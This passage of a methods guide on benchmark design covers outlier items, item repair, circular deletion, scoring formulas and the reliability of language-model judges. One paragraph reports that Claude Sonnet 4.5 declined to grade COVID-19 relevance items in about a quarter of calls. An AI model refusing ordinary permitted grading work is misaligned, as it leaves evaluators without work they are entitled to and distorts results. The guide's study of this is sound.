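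Vendrow and colleagues point out that their method can miss ambiguous questions. Nobody inspected an ambiguous question if every model's answer happened to fit the same reading as the key. A newer model whose answer fits the other reading would lose a mark unfairly, so someone should read a new model's errors before treating them as genuine, even on a cleaned benchmark.

### Why a sound item should stay

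Two of the errors that Vendrow and colleagues found were examples of wider weaknesses. One question gave a passage about history and asked which of two events happened second. Gemini 1.5 Pro worked out the order correctly but then named the first event. When the researchers generated more questions in this form, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Mistral Small each failed more than 85 per cent of them.

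The other weakness concerned division. In one problem, a school has 67 classrooms of 66 students and each bus has 6 seats, so the school needs exactly 737 buses. The June version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet calculated 737, wrote that there can't be a fraction of a bus, and rounded up to 738. It made this mistake in 20 per cent of similar problems whose answers were prime numbers. If Vendrow and colleagues had discarded the original failures as outliers, they would probably have missed both patterns.

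Keeping a sensitive item can make the score less stable, but deleting it wouldn't fix a shortage of base items. It's more useful to write perhaps 20 new items that test the suspected weakness. If the model fails most of them, the weakness is real, and if it passes them, the original failure was probably specific to that item. The new items should have their own score, or the benchmark will overrepresent one kind of question.

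*Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* (Makin and Orban de Xivry, 2019) similarly advises neuroscientists to be very cautious about removing an extreme value, because it may be a genuine observation.

A designer also should not delete an item just because models disagree with its key. *AI-Enabled Quality Assurance for Multiple-Choice Assessment Items* (Moore and Diana, 2026) reviews a study by Gérard and colleagues that used two language models to flag problems in clinical pharmacology questions. When both models gave the same answer and it differed from the key, the question had a real problem only 54.6 per cent of the time, so deleting every flagged question would have removed nearly as many sound questions as faulty ones. The check also missed about two thirds of the problem questions.

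### Rewriting can replace one fault with another

The largest careful repair so far is of Humanity's Last Exam. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, kept 668 of the exam's 2,500 questions unchanged and revised 1,143. They couldn't settle the other 689, so they published those as a separate "uncertain" set, stating the source of the doubt and the kind of expert needed to resolve it.

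Two teams of experts independently proposed repairs, and a further group chose or combined them. Each repair had to be the smallest edit that fixed the fault without changing what the question tested. If an item needed more than that, they classed it as not repairable.

This rule is hard to apply, as one of their own examples shows. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts text and a larger one accepts or rejects each word. The question asked how often the larger model would accept a draft if both models were the same. The repair changed the answer from "slightly less than always", which accounted for chips rounding numbers differently in the two steps, to "always". The new answer is correct in theory, but an engineer could defend the old one, so the repair arguably turned a practical question into a theoretical one.

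On the questions whose text or key changed, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 14.4 to 52.5 per cent. That is higher than its 43.3 per cent on the whole repaired benchmark, which is odd for questions from the same exam. One likely reason is that Zhai and colleagues compared the keys with answers from several leading models, which makes wrong keys easiest to notice on questions that models can solve. Wrong keys may remain on questions that models can't solve.

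Automatic rewriting is cheaper but less reliable. Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026), in *BenchMarker*, built a toolkit that uses language models to check multiple-choice questions for three kinds of flaw:

- text that already appears online
- options that give the answer away
- breaches of 19 rules from education research on writing exam questions, such as avoiding vague wording and having only one right answer.

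Their checks suggest that in seven of 12 benchmarks, more than 90 per cent of questions break at least two of the writing rules. In HellaSwag, a test of common sense, every sampled question did, so deleting such questions would leave nothing.

They then gave GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet and Qwen-235B questions from TruthfulQA, with a list of the writing errors in each question, and asked for corrected versions. The share of questions with at least two errors fell from 97 per cent to between 64 and 68 per cent, depending on the model. But 56 to 68 per cent of the revised questions had an error that the original didn't, and only 26 to 32 per cent had no errors.

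Moore and Diana (Moore also worked on *BenchMarker*) caution that the toolkit produced these figures and experts did not confirm them. The best judge's agreement with human annotators on writing errors was 0.53, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Each question goes through 19 checks, so if each check independently had a 4 per cent chance of a false alarm, 54 per cent of the revised questions would appear to have a new error. The true share with new errors could therefore be much lower than 56 per cent.

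Some of the new faults are certainly real, though. To make MMLU harder, MMLU-Pro added wrong options written by language models. One question asks how an element's atomic number changes after it emits certain particles, and the correct option is "zero". One of the added wrong options, "does not change", means the same thing. Balepur and colleagues estimate that the share of questions with more than one correct option rose from 10 to 22 per cent.

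A rewritten item can also read well but no longer test the intended content. Moore and Diana describe an experiment by Firoozi and colleagues in which a program using GPT-4o revised 20 economics questions. Experts judged 17 of the revisions flawless, but only 14 still tested the intended content. In another study, by Iembo and colleagues, four of its authors preferred the revised questions, while ten outside reviewers found no significant difference overall. So it's best to have someone compare the two versions without knowing which is the repair. In a templated benchmark, rewriting a base item also requires creating a new set of variants and repeating all the checks that the first set went through.

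### Why deleting items after seeing the results is circular

In the earlier example, a model has an error rate of 5.7 per cent, mostly because of two sensitive base items out of 50. Suppose a second model is equally good but has a different pair of sensitive items. If the designer deletes the first model's pair as outliers, that model's error rate falls to 2.0 per cent and the second model's rises to 5.9. The first model then looks almost three times as reliable as the second, although the two are equally good.

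Makin and Orban de Xivry call this circular analysis, or "double dipping". The researcher uses the same data to choose what to analyse and to draw the conclusion. They give removing outliers after the fact as an example.

A milder form of the problem occurs even if the designer deletes only faulty items. If reviewers read only the items that a model failed, every correction either raises the model's score or leaves it unchanged. Faults that gave the model undeserved marks stay in the benchmark.

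OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of a benchmark of 500 software repairs that automatic tests mark. Engineers reviewed the 138 tasks that the model o3 hadn't consistently solved in 64 attempts, and found serious faults in 59.4 per cent of them, or about 82 tasks. That is 16 per cent of the benchmark, but they didn't review the other 362 tasks. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead.

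Then a second audit, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, concluded that about 30 per cent of SWE-Bench Pro was broken too, and OpenAI withdrew the recommendation. In 9.4 per cent of the tasks, the fault reviewers chose most often was tests too weak to reject an incomplete repair. Reviewing only failures would tend to miss such faults.

The designer can reduce the problem by writing down the rule before running any model. The rule should cover what triggers an inspection, what counts as a fault and who decides. Reviewers should read the items without knowing which models failed them, and the set they read should include a random sample of items that the models got right. The rule also has to be based on faults in the item. "Delete any item with an error rate above 80 per cent" would still remove items that reveal real weaknesses, even if the designer had chosen that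 rule a year in advance.

It also helps to find suspect items with one group of models and report scores for a different group. Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, shows how much the choice of model can matter. Ovcharov started with 11,990 multiple-choice questions for would-be judges in Ukraine, showed Claude Haiku 4.5 only the answer options, in eight random orders, and removed the questions it got right at least five times. This left 8,128 questions.

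Haiku then scored 20.4 per cent on the remaining questions without seeing them, less than the 25 per cent expected from guessing. This doesn't show that the filter worked, because removing the questions Haiku had guessed correctly was bound to lower its score. GPT-5.6, which had no part in the selection, scored 51.5 per cent. Most of the other models that Ovcharov tested scored close to chance, so the filter may appear to work until someone tests a stronger model.

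Removing items based on one model's answers can also distort the results of related models. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) tested filters that remove questions that are easy for a chosen model. It reports that such a filter never improved the rank of a model built on the same pretrained model as the filter. Deleting the items that a model fails should instead favour related models. Selecting items with one version of a model and testing another is therefore not enough to avoid the distortion.

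Other benchmark designers have adopted versions of this safeguard. *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences* (2026) chooses items using only a training group of models, so the test group's results can't influence the choice. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a test of medical safety in Japanese, compares 15 models from the families that helped to filter its questions with three general models from other families. Three models are too few to rule out a moderate advantage, but readers can see where one might arise.

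Finally, designers will keep finding faults after publication, so each release needs a version number. The repairs to Humanity's Last Exam raised GPT-5.2's overall score from 33.4 to 43.3 per cent with no change to the model. A reader who compared an old score with a new one would mistake the effect of the repairs for progress in the model. If a fault turns up in the reported results, the designer should repair it in the next version, when every model can be rescored.

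Deleted items are also worth archiving because an unexpected success on one may reveal that a model has seen the answer, even though a faulty item can't measure ability. OpenAI noticed that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company's reviewers considered almost impossible as written. In one case, the model's reasoning showed that it recalled details of the published solution.

### Five ways of combining the same marks

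A designer can limit the influence of a few items without deleting any by changing the scoring formula. The table shows invented marks for five base items, with the same four templates applied to each.

| Base item | Variant 1 | Variant 2 | Variant 3 | Variant 4 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Right | Right | Right | Right | 100% |
| B | Right | Right | Right | Right | 100% |
| C | Right | Right | Right | Wrong | 75% |
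| D | Right | Wrong | Right | Right | 75% |
| E | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 0% |

The last column of the next table shows what each score would be if the model failed only variant 1 of item E.

| Score | Calculation | Result | If E improves to 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | (100 + 100 + 75 + 75 + 0)/5 | 70% | 85% |
| Trimmed mean, without the highest and lowest items | (100 + 75 + 75)/3 | 83.3% | 83.3% |
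| Median | Middle item of the five | 75% | 75% |
| Worst-variant accuracy | Lowest column, 3 right out of 5 | 60% | 80% |
| Items right under every variant | A and B, 2 out of 5 | 40% | 40% |

The trimmed mean and the median don't change when item E improves from complete failure to three right answers out of four. They therefore limit the effect of an undetected error in the answer key, but they can also hide a severe weakness in the model. In the example with 50 base items, trimming two items from each end would give an error rate of 2.0 per cent instead of 5.7. Trimming also removes different items for different models, so two models are no longer scored on quite the same test. The trimmed mean works better as a check than as the main score. A large gap between it and the ordinary mean, such as 83.3 against 70, is a sign that a few items have a lot of influence.

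Worst-variant accuracy is the average accuracy under the template that gives the lowest result. It suits a designer who wants to know how much an unlucky choice of wording could lower the score on the whole benchmark. But one faulty template can determine it, and the lowest of many noisy averages will be too low by chance. The designer can avoid the second problem by choosing the worst template on half the base items and measuring accuracy under that template on the other half.

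The share of items a model gets right under every variant suits uses where a single wrong answer matters, but it treats C, with one failure, the same as E, with four. It also depends heavily on the number of variants, so readers can't interpret it unless the designer reports that number. If a model has an independent 2 per cent chance of failing each variant, it will get every variant of an item right 92 per cent of the time with four variants, but only 67 per cent with twenty.

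For most benchmarks, the mean is the best main score because every item counts and the result is easy to interpret. Publishing the last two measures next to it requires no extra marking, since they are calculated from the same marks.

### What to disclose about outliers

Practice still varies a lot. In early 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sought comments on draft guidance for benchmark evaluations, and its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes consistent practices as only beginning to emerge. A separate NIST report, AI 800-3, recommends statistical models that estimate each item's difficulty and show where the variation in scores comes from. Even without such a model, a designer can publish the scores for every variant so that readers can find the outliers.

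The report should also say which items had unusual results, what the reviewers found and how much each decision changed the score. For the invented benchmark with 50 base items, a short note would be enough:

> This is version 1.1, with 50 base items and 20 variants of each. We used models A, B and C to find suspect items, and we report scores for models D to H, which come from other families. We wrote the inspection rule before the first run. Reviewers read three suspect items and ten random ones, corrected one key and removed two ambiguous items, which are in the archive with the reasons. Model D got 57 of 1,000 variants wrong (5.7 per cent, clustered standard error 2.6 points). On version 1.0 it got 117 of 1,040 wrong (11.3 per cent). Items 12 and 31 account for 38 of the 57 errors. Two people solved both items without seeing the key and found no fault, so we kept them. Without these two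 items, the error rate would be 2.0 per cent. Model D answered all 20 variants correctly for 58 per cent of the items.

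## When the grader is a language model

Many benchmarks ask for summaries, advice or explanations, which are usually harder to mark than numerical answers. They often use an LLM judge, a language model that grades or compares other models' outputs. Hua and colleagues found that average scores were steadier with such a judge than with rigid scoring rules. But the judge also has a prompt, and its grades can depend on how that prompt is worded. A base item may therefore look unstable because the grade changed, even though the answer didn't.

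### Did the answer change, or only the grade?

Suppose a judge passes a model's answers to ten of an item's 20 variants and fails the other ten. To find out why, the designer saves the 20 answers and has the judge grade each one ten times with the same grading prompt. As with base items and variants, the variance of the grades splits into a part between answers and a part within them. The part within answers measures how much the judge's grades vary when the text stays the same. These three invented items all have the same total variance, 0.25.

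| Item | Grades of the stored answers | Between answers | Within answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | Ten answers always pass, ten always fail | 0.25 | 0 |
| Y | Every answer passes half the time | 0 | 0.25 |
| Z | Ten answers pass 80% of the time, ten pass 20% | 0.09 | 0.16 |

Only item X's marks depend entirely on the answers. Item Y's answers may all be equally good. Even then, with ten grades per answer, chance in the grading would produce a variance of about 0.025 between the answers' pass rates, so a variance that small is not evidence that the answers differ in quality.

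Next, the designer rewords the grading prompt and has the judge grade the same stored answers again, several times per wording. If an answer always passes under one wording and always fails under another, the judge is sensitive to the prompt's wording. This step matters most at temperature 0, where repeating one prompt may not reveal the problem at all.

Grading the same answers again doesn't reveal mistakes that the judge makes consistently. A judge that always rejects "18 dollars" because the answer key has "18" will give the same wrong grade each time. Rewording a question can also change the style of the model's answer, and a judge that favours long answers may then consistently give two equally good answers different grades. The rewording would seem to have changed whether the model answered correctly, so someone still has to read a few pairs of answers that got different grades.

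*Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026) measures the variance between a model's answers separately from the variance between repeated grades of the same answer. It collects three answers from each model to each prompt and has a panel of judges grade each answer three times. The answers contributed about 1.6 to 3.1 times as much variance as the regrading, so the paper recommends collecting more answers before adding more grades.

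Switching to a different judge usually changes scores more than rerunning the same one. In *MÖVE* (2026), a German benchmark for the public sector, scores from three judges differed 2 to 4 times as much as one judge's scores did over ten runs. If one judge is simply stricter than another, every score shifts by a similar amount and the same items still stand out. *CyclicJudge* (2026) found that these shifts were the main source of uncertainty when one judge graded one answer per question.

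Disagreements between judges about particular answers are worse for finding sensitive items than differences in overall strictness. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) measured both effects on a safety benchmark. Differences in overall strictness accounted for 43.8 per cent of the variance, and disagreements about particular answers accounted for another 16.7 per cent. A list of sensitive items made with one judge may therefore not hold for another.

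### Verdicts that change when nothing else does

Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, asked two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, which of two responses was better. Each model compared 29 pairs of high-quality responses, 50 times each, at temperature 1. On average, about 14 per cent of verdicts differed from the model's most common verdict on that pair.

The instability was as uneven as the errors in reworded benchmarks. Median instability was 4 per cent for one judge and 6 per cent for the other, but each judge exceeded 20 per cent on eight pairs. A single verdict matched the majority verdict from 50 trials in 86.6 per cent of cases. For the 15 less stable pairs, it took the majority of 15 votes to reach 90 per cent agreement. Yagubyan randomised the order of the responses between trials, so the order may have caused some of the changes in verdict.

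A smaller test compared two grading prompts on ten of the pairs, with 20 trials per prompt. Switching prompts changed the majority verdict on two of the ten pairs for GPT-4o-mini and three for GPT-4.1-mini, or 5 of 20 cases altogether. Even if the 20 cases were independent, the 95 per cent interval for this rate would run from about 9 to 49 per cent.

Noise could explain some of the five changes too. If a judge is evenly split on a pair, two batches of 20 verdicts will have opposite majorities about a third of the time, even with the same prompt. One of the prompts also added step-by-step instructions, so it changed more than the wording. The test is still a good reason to check a grading prompt, though it doesn't reliably show how often the prompt matters.

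### JudgeSense

*JudgeSense* is a much larger test, with 880 items and 25 judges, and it also measures the noise. It rewords only the instruction to the judge and leaves the text being judged unchanged. For example, one instruction reads "Is this statement factually correct? Answer YES or NO only." and another "Is the following statement accurate? Answer with one word: YES or NO."

Each judge grades an item under two wordings and also under an exact repeat. Agreement across wordings is the share of items that get the same verdict under both wordings. Agreement on repeats is the share that get the same verdict when the wording is repeated exactly. The main result is agreement across wordings minus agreement on repeats, so a judge that agrees with itself on 79 per cent of rewordings and 99 per cent of repeats gets −20 percentage points.

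| Task | What the judge does | Items | Judges counted | Average difference (points) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | Rates a summary from 1 to 5 | 250 | 19 | −18.1 | 2.6 |
| Factuality | Decides whether a statement is correct | 250 | 24 | −5.7 | 1.2 |
| Preference | Picks the better of two responses | 130 | 20 | −4.5 | 1.2 |
| Relevance | Picks the more relevant of two passages | 250 | 24 | −3.4 | 1.0 |

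The developers treated judges from the same company as related when they calculated standard errors, for the same reason that a test designer clusters the variants of one base item. Seven of the 25 judges are Qwen models from Alibaba. Rewording reduced agreement on all four tasks, but the loss was clearly larger than 2 points, the smallest effect the developers considered meaningful, only for coherence and factuality. If they had treated the judges as independent, the loss would have appeared clearly larger than 2 points on all four tasks.

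Much of the large effect for coherence comes from its five-point scale, which gives a rating more ways to change. Most changes were by one step on the scale. When the developers reduced the ratings to "high" (4 or 5) and "low" (1 to 3), the average loss fell from 18.1 to 7.4 points. The two-way tasks may understate changes, because a judge's confidence in a "yes" can fall a lot without changing its verdict. Using fewer categories can make grades steadier, but it gives less detail about quality.

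Larger judges weren't reliably steadier. Among three Qwen3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters, size didn't predict the loss on any task.

A judge can give consistent ratings and still be inaccurate. On coherence, the most accurate of the 25 judges matched the experts' rating in 45.2 per cent of cases, while always answering 4 would have matched it in 34.8 per cent.

Refusals can also look like unstable grades. The relevance passages are about COVID-19, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined to judge in 24.7 per cent of calls, while Claude Haiku 4.5 never declined. A program that records a refusal as a failed answer would make medical items look sensitive to rewording. It's better to count refusals separately for each item, especially since a rewording can change whether the judge answers.

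### Why a noisy judge can look robust

Subtracting the agreement on repeats to correct for noise can hide a strong effect of wording. Suppose a rewording lowers a judge's probability of saying "yes" to an item from 0.55 to 0.45. At temperature 1, two repeats agree 50.5 per cent of the time (0.55² + 0.45²), and two different wordings agree 49.5 per cent of the time (2 × 0.55 × 0.45). The difference is only −1 percentage point, although the rewording lowered the probability of "yes" by 10 points.

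At temperature 0, the same judge given the same two wordings always gives its more probable answer, which is "yes" under one wording and "no" under the other. Agreement is therefore 0% between the wordings and 100% between repeats of the same wording, a difference of −100 points.

In general, if a judge gives verdict *k* with probability *p*ₖ under one wording and *q*ₖ under the other, the expected difference for an item is

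−½ Σ (*p*ₖ − *q*ₖ)².

Random sampling turns a switch from one verdict to another into a small shift in probability, and squaring makes that shift smaller. The formula can't give a positive number, so any real difference between two prompts would produce a result slightly below zero. The size of the loss is therefore more informative than a test of whether it is exactly zero.

Three judges' results on the coherence task show how misleading the difference can be.

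| Judge | Agreement on repeats (%) | Agreement across wordings (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100.0 | 66.8 | −33.2 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 90.2 | 84.0 | −6.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 63.0 | 62.8 | −0.2 |

DeepSeek V4 Flash changed its rating on more than a third of the summaries even when the prompt stayed the same, at temperature 0, although it looks almost perfectly robust in the last column. *JudgeSense* therefore doesn't interpret a difference when agreement on repeats is below 90 per cent. This rule excludes 11 of the 98 combinations of judge and task that have a result. Including them would reduce the average loss on coherence from 18.1 to 15.8 points. A designer who plans to grade each answer once should also look at the plain agreement across wordings, because noise and wording will both affect the grades.

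The way a program calls the judge can also affect how reliable its grades are. The developers ran Claude Haiku 4.5 again through an agent program that sent items in batches of fifty. On coherence, agreement on repeats fell from 99.8 to 68.4 per cent, and agreement across wordings fell from 79.2 to 56.0 per cent. The gap between the two shrank from −20.6 to −12.4 points, even though the grades had become much less reliable. This was only one judge in one program, but it's a good reason to test a judge in the setup that the benchmark will use.

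*JudgeSense* tries only one pair of wordings on each item, so it can't show whether a given judge's verdict changes are concentrated in a few items. To find out, a designer would need to grade each stored answer with several prompts.

### The version that its developers withdrew

The developers withdrew the first version of *JudgeSense* after reviewers found serious faults. It had only 75 items, written directly into the code, although the description said they came from existing benchmarks. In the comparison tasks, the correct response always came first, and most judges got perfect consistency scores by answering "A" every time.

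One factuality template also reversed the meaning of the answers by asking whether a response contained errors and telling the judge to answer "no" if it was accurate. In the other templates, "yes" meant "accurate", so a judge that followed both instructions correctly gave opposite answers, and the program counted each pair as a flip.

The developers recognised this fault partly because every judge had nearly the same flip rate on pairs that included the inverted template. Real sensitivity usually varies from judge to judge, so a uniform rate suggests a fault in the test. The same check works for the templates of an ordinary benchmark.

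Rebuilding the benchmark introduced new faults, which the developers caught before release. The program alternated between true and false statements and rotated through the templates in step, so the template revealed the answer. Some responses also had contradictory labels, marked as better in one comparison and worse in another, so a consistent judge would have lost marks on nearly half of the preference items.

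The developers now look for such faults by testing rules that require no understanding. If a rule like this did much better than chance, a judge could appear accurate without reading the texts. Always choosing the first option scores 50.0 per cent on both comparison tasks. Choosing the longer text scores 48.2 per cent on relevance and 50.8 per cent on preference.

### Diagnosing a judge with item response theory

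Agreement rates don't show whether a judge is sensitive to its prompt or can't tell good texts from bad ones. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, separate the two with a model from educational testing. The texts being graded take the place of the students, and each wording of the grading prompt acts as an exam question. The probability that text *j* gets a rating of at least *k* under wording *p* is

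*P*(rating ≥ *k*) = σ(*α*ₚ(*θ*ⱼ − *β*ₚₖ)),

where σ is the S-shaped curve used earlier for auditing answer keys. *θ*ⱼ is the quality of the text as this judge perceives it, and it is the same under every wording. *α*ₚ measures how sharply a wording separates good texts from bad ones, and *β*ₚₖ is the quality a text needs to reach rating *k*.

They tested seven judges on an original prompt and three slightly altered versions, with typing errors, extra line breaks or a few synonyms. From the fitted model they calculate two numbers:

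- Prompt consistency. For each wording, they measure how much quality varies among texts that got the same rating. They then divide the standard deviation of this figure across wordings by its mean. A result below 0.1 counts as consistent.
- Marginal reliability. This is the variance of the estimated qualities divided by that variance plus the average uncertainty of the estimates. A result above 0.7 counts as acceptable.

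| Judge and what it rated in summaries | Prompt consistency (lower is better) | Marginal reliability (higher is better) | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, relevance | 0.05 | 0.92 | Acceptable on both |
| GPT-4o-mini, fluency | 0.60 | 0.89 | Sensitive to the wording of the prompt |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, consistency with the source | 0.07 | 0.55 | Steady, but separates the texts poorly |

More detailed grading instructions usually made judges less sensitive to wording. An exception was Llama 4 Scout rating the coherence of dialogues, where detailed instructions with step-by-step reasoning worsened prompt consistency from 0.33 to 0.53 (lower is better). Changing a three-point scale to a five-point one raised marginal reliability to at least 0.90 on all three criteria tested. This seems to conflict with *JudgeSense*, where a wider scale gave ratings more room to change, but a finer scale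 can carry more information about quality and still produce more flips.

Any judge will have low marginal reliability when the texts it grades barely differ in quality. Choi and colleagues attribute low marginal reliability to basic limitations of the judge, but that can't be the whole explanation, because all seven judges had reliabilities between 0.34 and 0.53 when grading whether a dialogue was understandable. The judges could only answer yes or no, and perhaps nearly all the dialogues were understandable.

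The prompt consistency measure also can't detect when a wording makes a judge uniformly harsher. Suppose texts rated 2 to 5 under one wording get 1 to 4 under another. The same texts still share a rating, so the measure doesn't change, even though some answers may now fail. A designer should therefore compare the thresholds *β*ₚₖ between wordings too. The method also needs ratings on a scale, and because it diagnoses a judge as a whole, it can't show which verdicts are wrong.

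### Ranking single verdicts by risk

Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, estimate the probability that a panel of judges is wrong about a single item, without using the correct answers. Their method, SCUR, takes the probability that each judge gives to each of two options. It fits a model in which the log-odds depend on the item, the judge's general leanings and the grading conditions, such as the order of the options or the strictness of the instructions.

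Three signals come from that model. Preference uncertainty is high when the panel's average probability is close to a half. Cross-entropy is high when a judge is unsure, or confidently disagrees with what the other judges' answers would predict. Perturbation sensitivity is high when changing the grading conditions should change the probabilities a lot. SCUR turns each signal into a percentile between 0 and 1 by comparing it with other unlabelled items, and combines them as

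risk = 1 − [(1 − *z*ᵤ)(1 − *z*꜀)(1 − *z*ₛ)]^(1/3).

For one item, the panel had voted three to two for the wrong response. The item's percentiles were 0.84, 0.78 and 0.75, so its risk is 1 − (0.16 × 0.22 × 0.25)^(1/3), or about 0.79.

Ba and colleagues tested SCUR on five benchmarks with panels of 5 to 17 judges. The table shows how often the majority verdict was wrong, first on all test items and then on the half that each method ranked safest. The simpler method uses only the uncertainty of the panel's average probability.

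| Benchmark | All items (%) | Safest half, simpler method (%) | Safest half, SCUR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena (human preferences) | 34.3 | 22.9 | 19.5 |
| HaluEval (invented facts) | 19.4 | 8.1 | 7.9 |
| MMLU | 23.0 | 7.9 | 6.2 |
| LLMBar (following instructions) | 37.1 | 29.0 | 23.8 |
| LLMEval² (general preferences) | 21.0 | 19.0 | 16.0 |

The average error rate falls from 26.9 per cent to 17.4 per cent with the simpler method and 14.7 per cent with SCUR, so the simpler method achieves most of the reduction. The last two rows come from test sets of only 83 and 40 items. The error rate among the safest Chatbot Arena verdicts is still high, at 19.5 per cent, although people often disagree about such preferences too.

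SCUR's advantage is clearer when the judges agree. Among items with identical votes, it assigned a higher risk to a wrong verdict than to a right one in 69 per cent of comparisons, against 61 per cent for the simpler method. SCUR also flagged a unanimous but wrong Chatbot Arena verdict because that verdict was extremely sensitive to perturbations.

That signal is only an indirect test of whether an item's grades change. SCUR estimates the typical effect of each grading condition from other items, then calculates how far that effect would move an item with the same margin as the one being scored. An item that reacts unusually to one set of instructions could therefore get an ordinary score. Ba and colleagues also warn that a low risk score doesn't guarantee a correct verdict, particularly when judges share a bias. Benchmark designers can best use the scores to choose which grades a person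 should check before calling an item sensitive.

### Whether a panel of judges helps

A panel of judges averages out errors that its members make independently, but judges often make the same errors. The formula for effective sample size applies to judges as it does to variants, with ρ as the average correlation between judges' errors.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation between judges was 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Adding more judges like them could not raise that number above about 2.6. The panel was right on 72.0 per cent of the items, and the best single judge on 71.8 per cent. On two similar datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9 per cent of the time.

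This comparison is a little unfair to panels, since a designer doesn't know in advance which judge will be best. The correct label was also the majority opinion of 100 people, and Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed, so some of the shared errors may be reasonable readings.

Asking one judge repeatedly helps even less. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), going from one vote to five raised the accuracy of Qwen3-1.7B only from 46.3 to 48.2 per cent. Repeated votes reduce sampling noise but don't correct mistakes the judge makes consistently.

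Stronger judges may share more of their errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on pairs of responses from RewardBench, where the better response in each pair is known. The models chose correctly 92 per cent of the time on average, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which makes the three equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. Adding five small open models to six frontier ones raised the effective number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8.

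More independent judges don't always give better verdicts, though. The mixed panel of eleven was right on 91.5 per cent of the RewardBench pairs, while GPT-5.6, Claude and Grok together were right on 93.3 per cent. On a set of safety comparisons, where the frontier models had less of an advantage, the mixed panel did best, with 71.3 per cent.

Treating every vote as separate evidence can also create false findings. When Hossain and colleagues compared better and worse responses in one RewardBench category, 28 per cent of their samples of 100 pairs gave a significant result only if each judge's vote counted as an independent observation. As with reworded questions, the remedy is to combine the votes on each item before calculating the standard error.

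The choice of judges can also bias a comparison. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) found that judges from all four model families it tested favoured responses from their own family. A majority vote among three judges from one company won't remove that preference. A panel still makes an item's grades steadier by reducing noise and the quirks of individual judges, but a designer needs some human grades to check whether the panel's grades are right.

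### When models write and approve the rewordings

Many studies use one language model to reword the questions and another to check that the meaning hasn't changed. If both models misread questions in the same way, the checker will approve the writer's mistakes. Suppose 8 per cent of paraphrases are faulty, and the checker never rejects a good one. If it catches four out of five faulty paraphrases, 1.7 per cent of approved paraphrases are faulty, and 29 per cent of base items with 20 approved variants have at least one faulty variant. If it catches only half because it shares the writer's misreadings, those figures rise to 4.2 and 57 per cent.

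The faults can also favour some of the tested models over others. Suppose a rewording accidentally changes the correct answer, but the writer and the checker both read it as the original question. A related model may make the same mistake, give the old answer and be marked correct. A model that reads the new text correctly is marked wrong, so it looks sensitive to the rewording on this item. In the study by Faghih and colleagues, GPT-4.1-mini wrote the paraphrases, helped to check them and was one of the models tested. The study also used a separate model and human annotators, and a stricter check by GPT-5 removed about half of GPT-4.1-mini's mismatches.

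A grader from the same family as the models being tested further reduces the test's independence from them. A rewording may prompt an answer in a style that the grader is biased towards, and the resulting high score would look like robustness. Grading the same answer again wouldn't reveal this.

Even unanimous approval from validators may not show that two instructions are equivalent. *JudgeSense* reports a model-based check of its instruction pairs in which every validator agreed that the pairs were equivalent. But the validators had consulted the program that generated the pairs and its tests of equivalence, instead of judging the wordings. The paper calls the check circular and disregards it.

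Instead, a program checks four simple properties of each pair of instructions. Both instructions must allow the same answers, keep the same polarity, use vocabulary from the same task and differ by more than a trivial edit. These checks can't prove that the two instructions require the same judgment. For instance, a judge might treat "factually correct" as a stricter standard than "accurate". The 880 items use only 40 pairs of instructions, so people could read them all, but nobody independent had done so for this release.

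Benchmarks that reword the questions themselves have thousands of pairs, so people can check only a sample. The designer can also plant faulty paraphrases written by a person among the good ones and count how many the model approves. If it approves 10 of 50, it misses about a fifth of faults of that kind, and the designer can use that rate to estimate how many remain in the benchmark.

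## Whether scores and rankings survive rewording

Most people use benchmark results to judge how good a model is, or which of two models is better. Rewording can change one of these conclusions without changing the other. If every model loses eight points, the original scores were too high but the ranking still holds. *When Benchmarks are Targets* (Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues, 2024) showed that small changes such as reordering the answer options could change the rankings on a leaderboard. Later studies seem to disagree about how often this happens, though much of the disagreement comes from how they count ranking changes.

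### Typing errors, padding and paraphrase

The October 2026 version of *Brittlebench* applies 15 perturbations to six multiple-choice benchmarks. Six of the perturbations damage spelling or spacing or drop small words, and three add five quotation marks, spaces or line breaks to each end of the prompt. Another three add text, such as a persona or an emotional appeal, and the last three are paraphrases written by GPT-4o. The table covers one perturbation from each of three kinds and shows the points each model lost, averaged over the six benchmarks. A minus sign means that the model improved.

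| Model | Typing errors | Quotation marks | Free paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.3 | 1.9 | −0.1 |
| GPT-5 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.5 | 4.6 | 0.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.5 | 16.5 | 0.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 9.3 | 7.2 | 0.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 0.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 7.1 | 10.5 | −2.1 |
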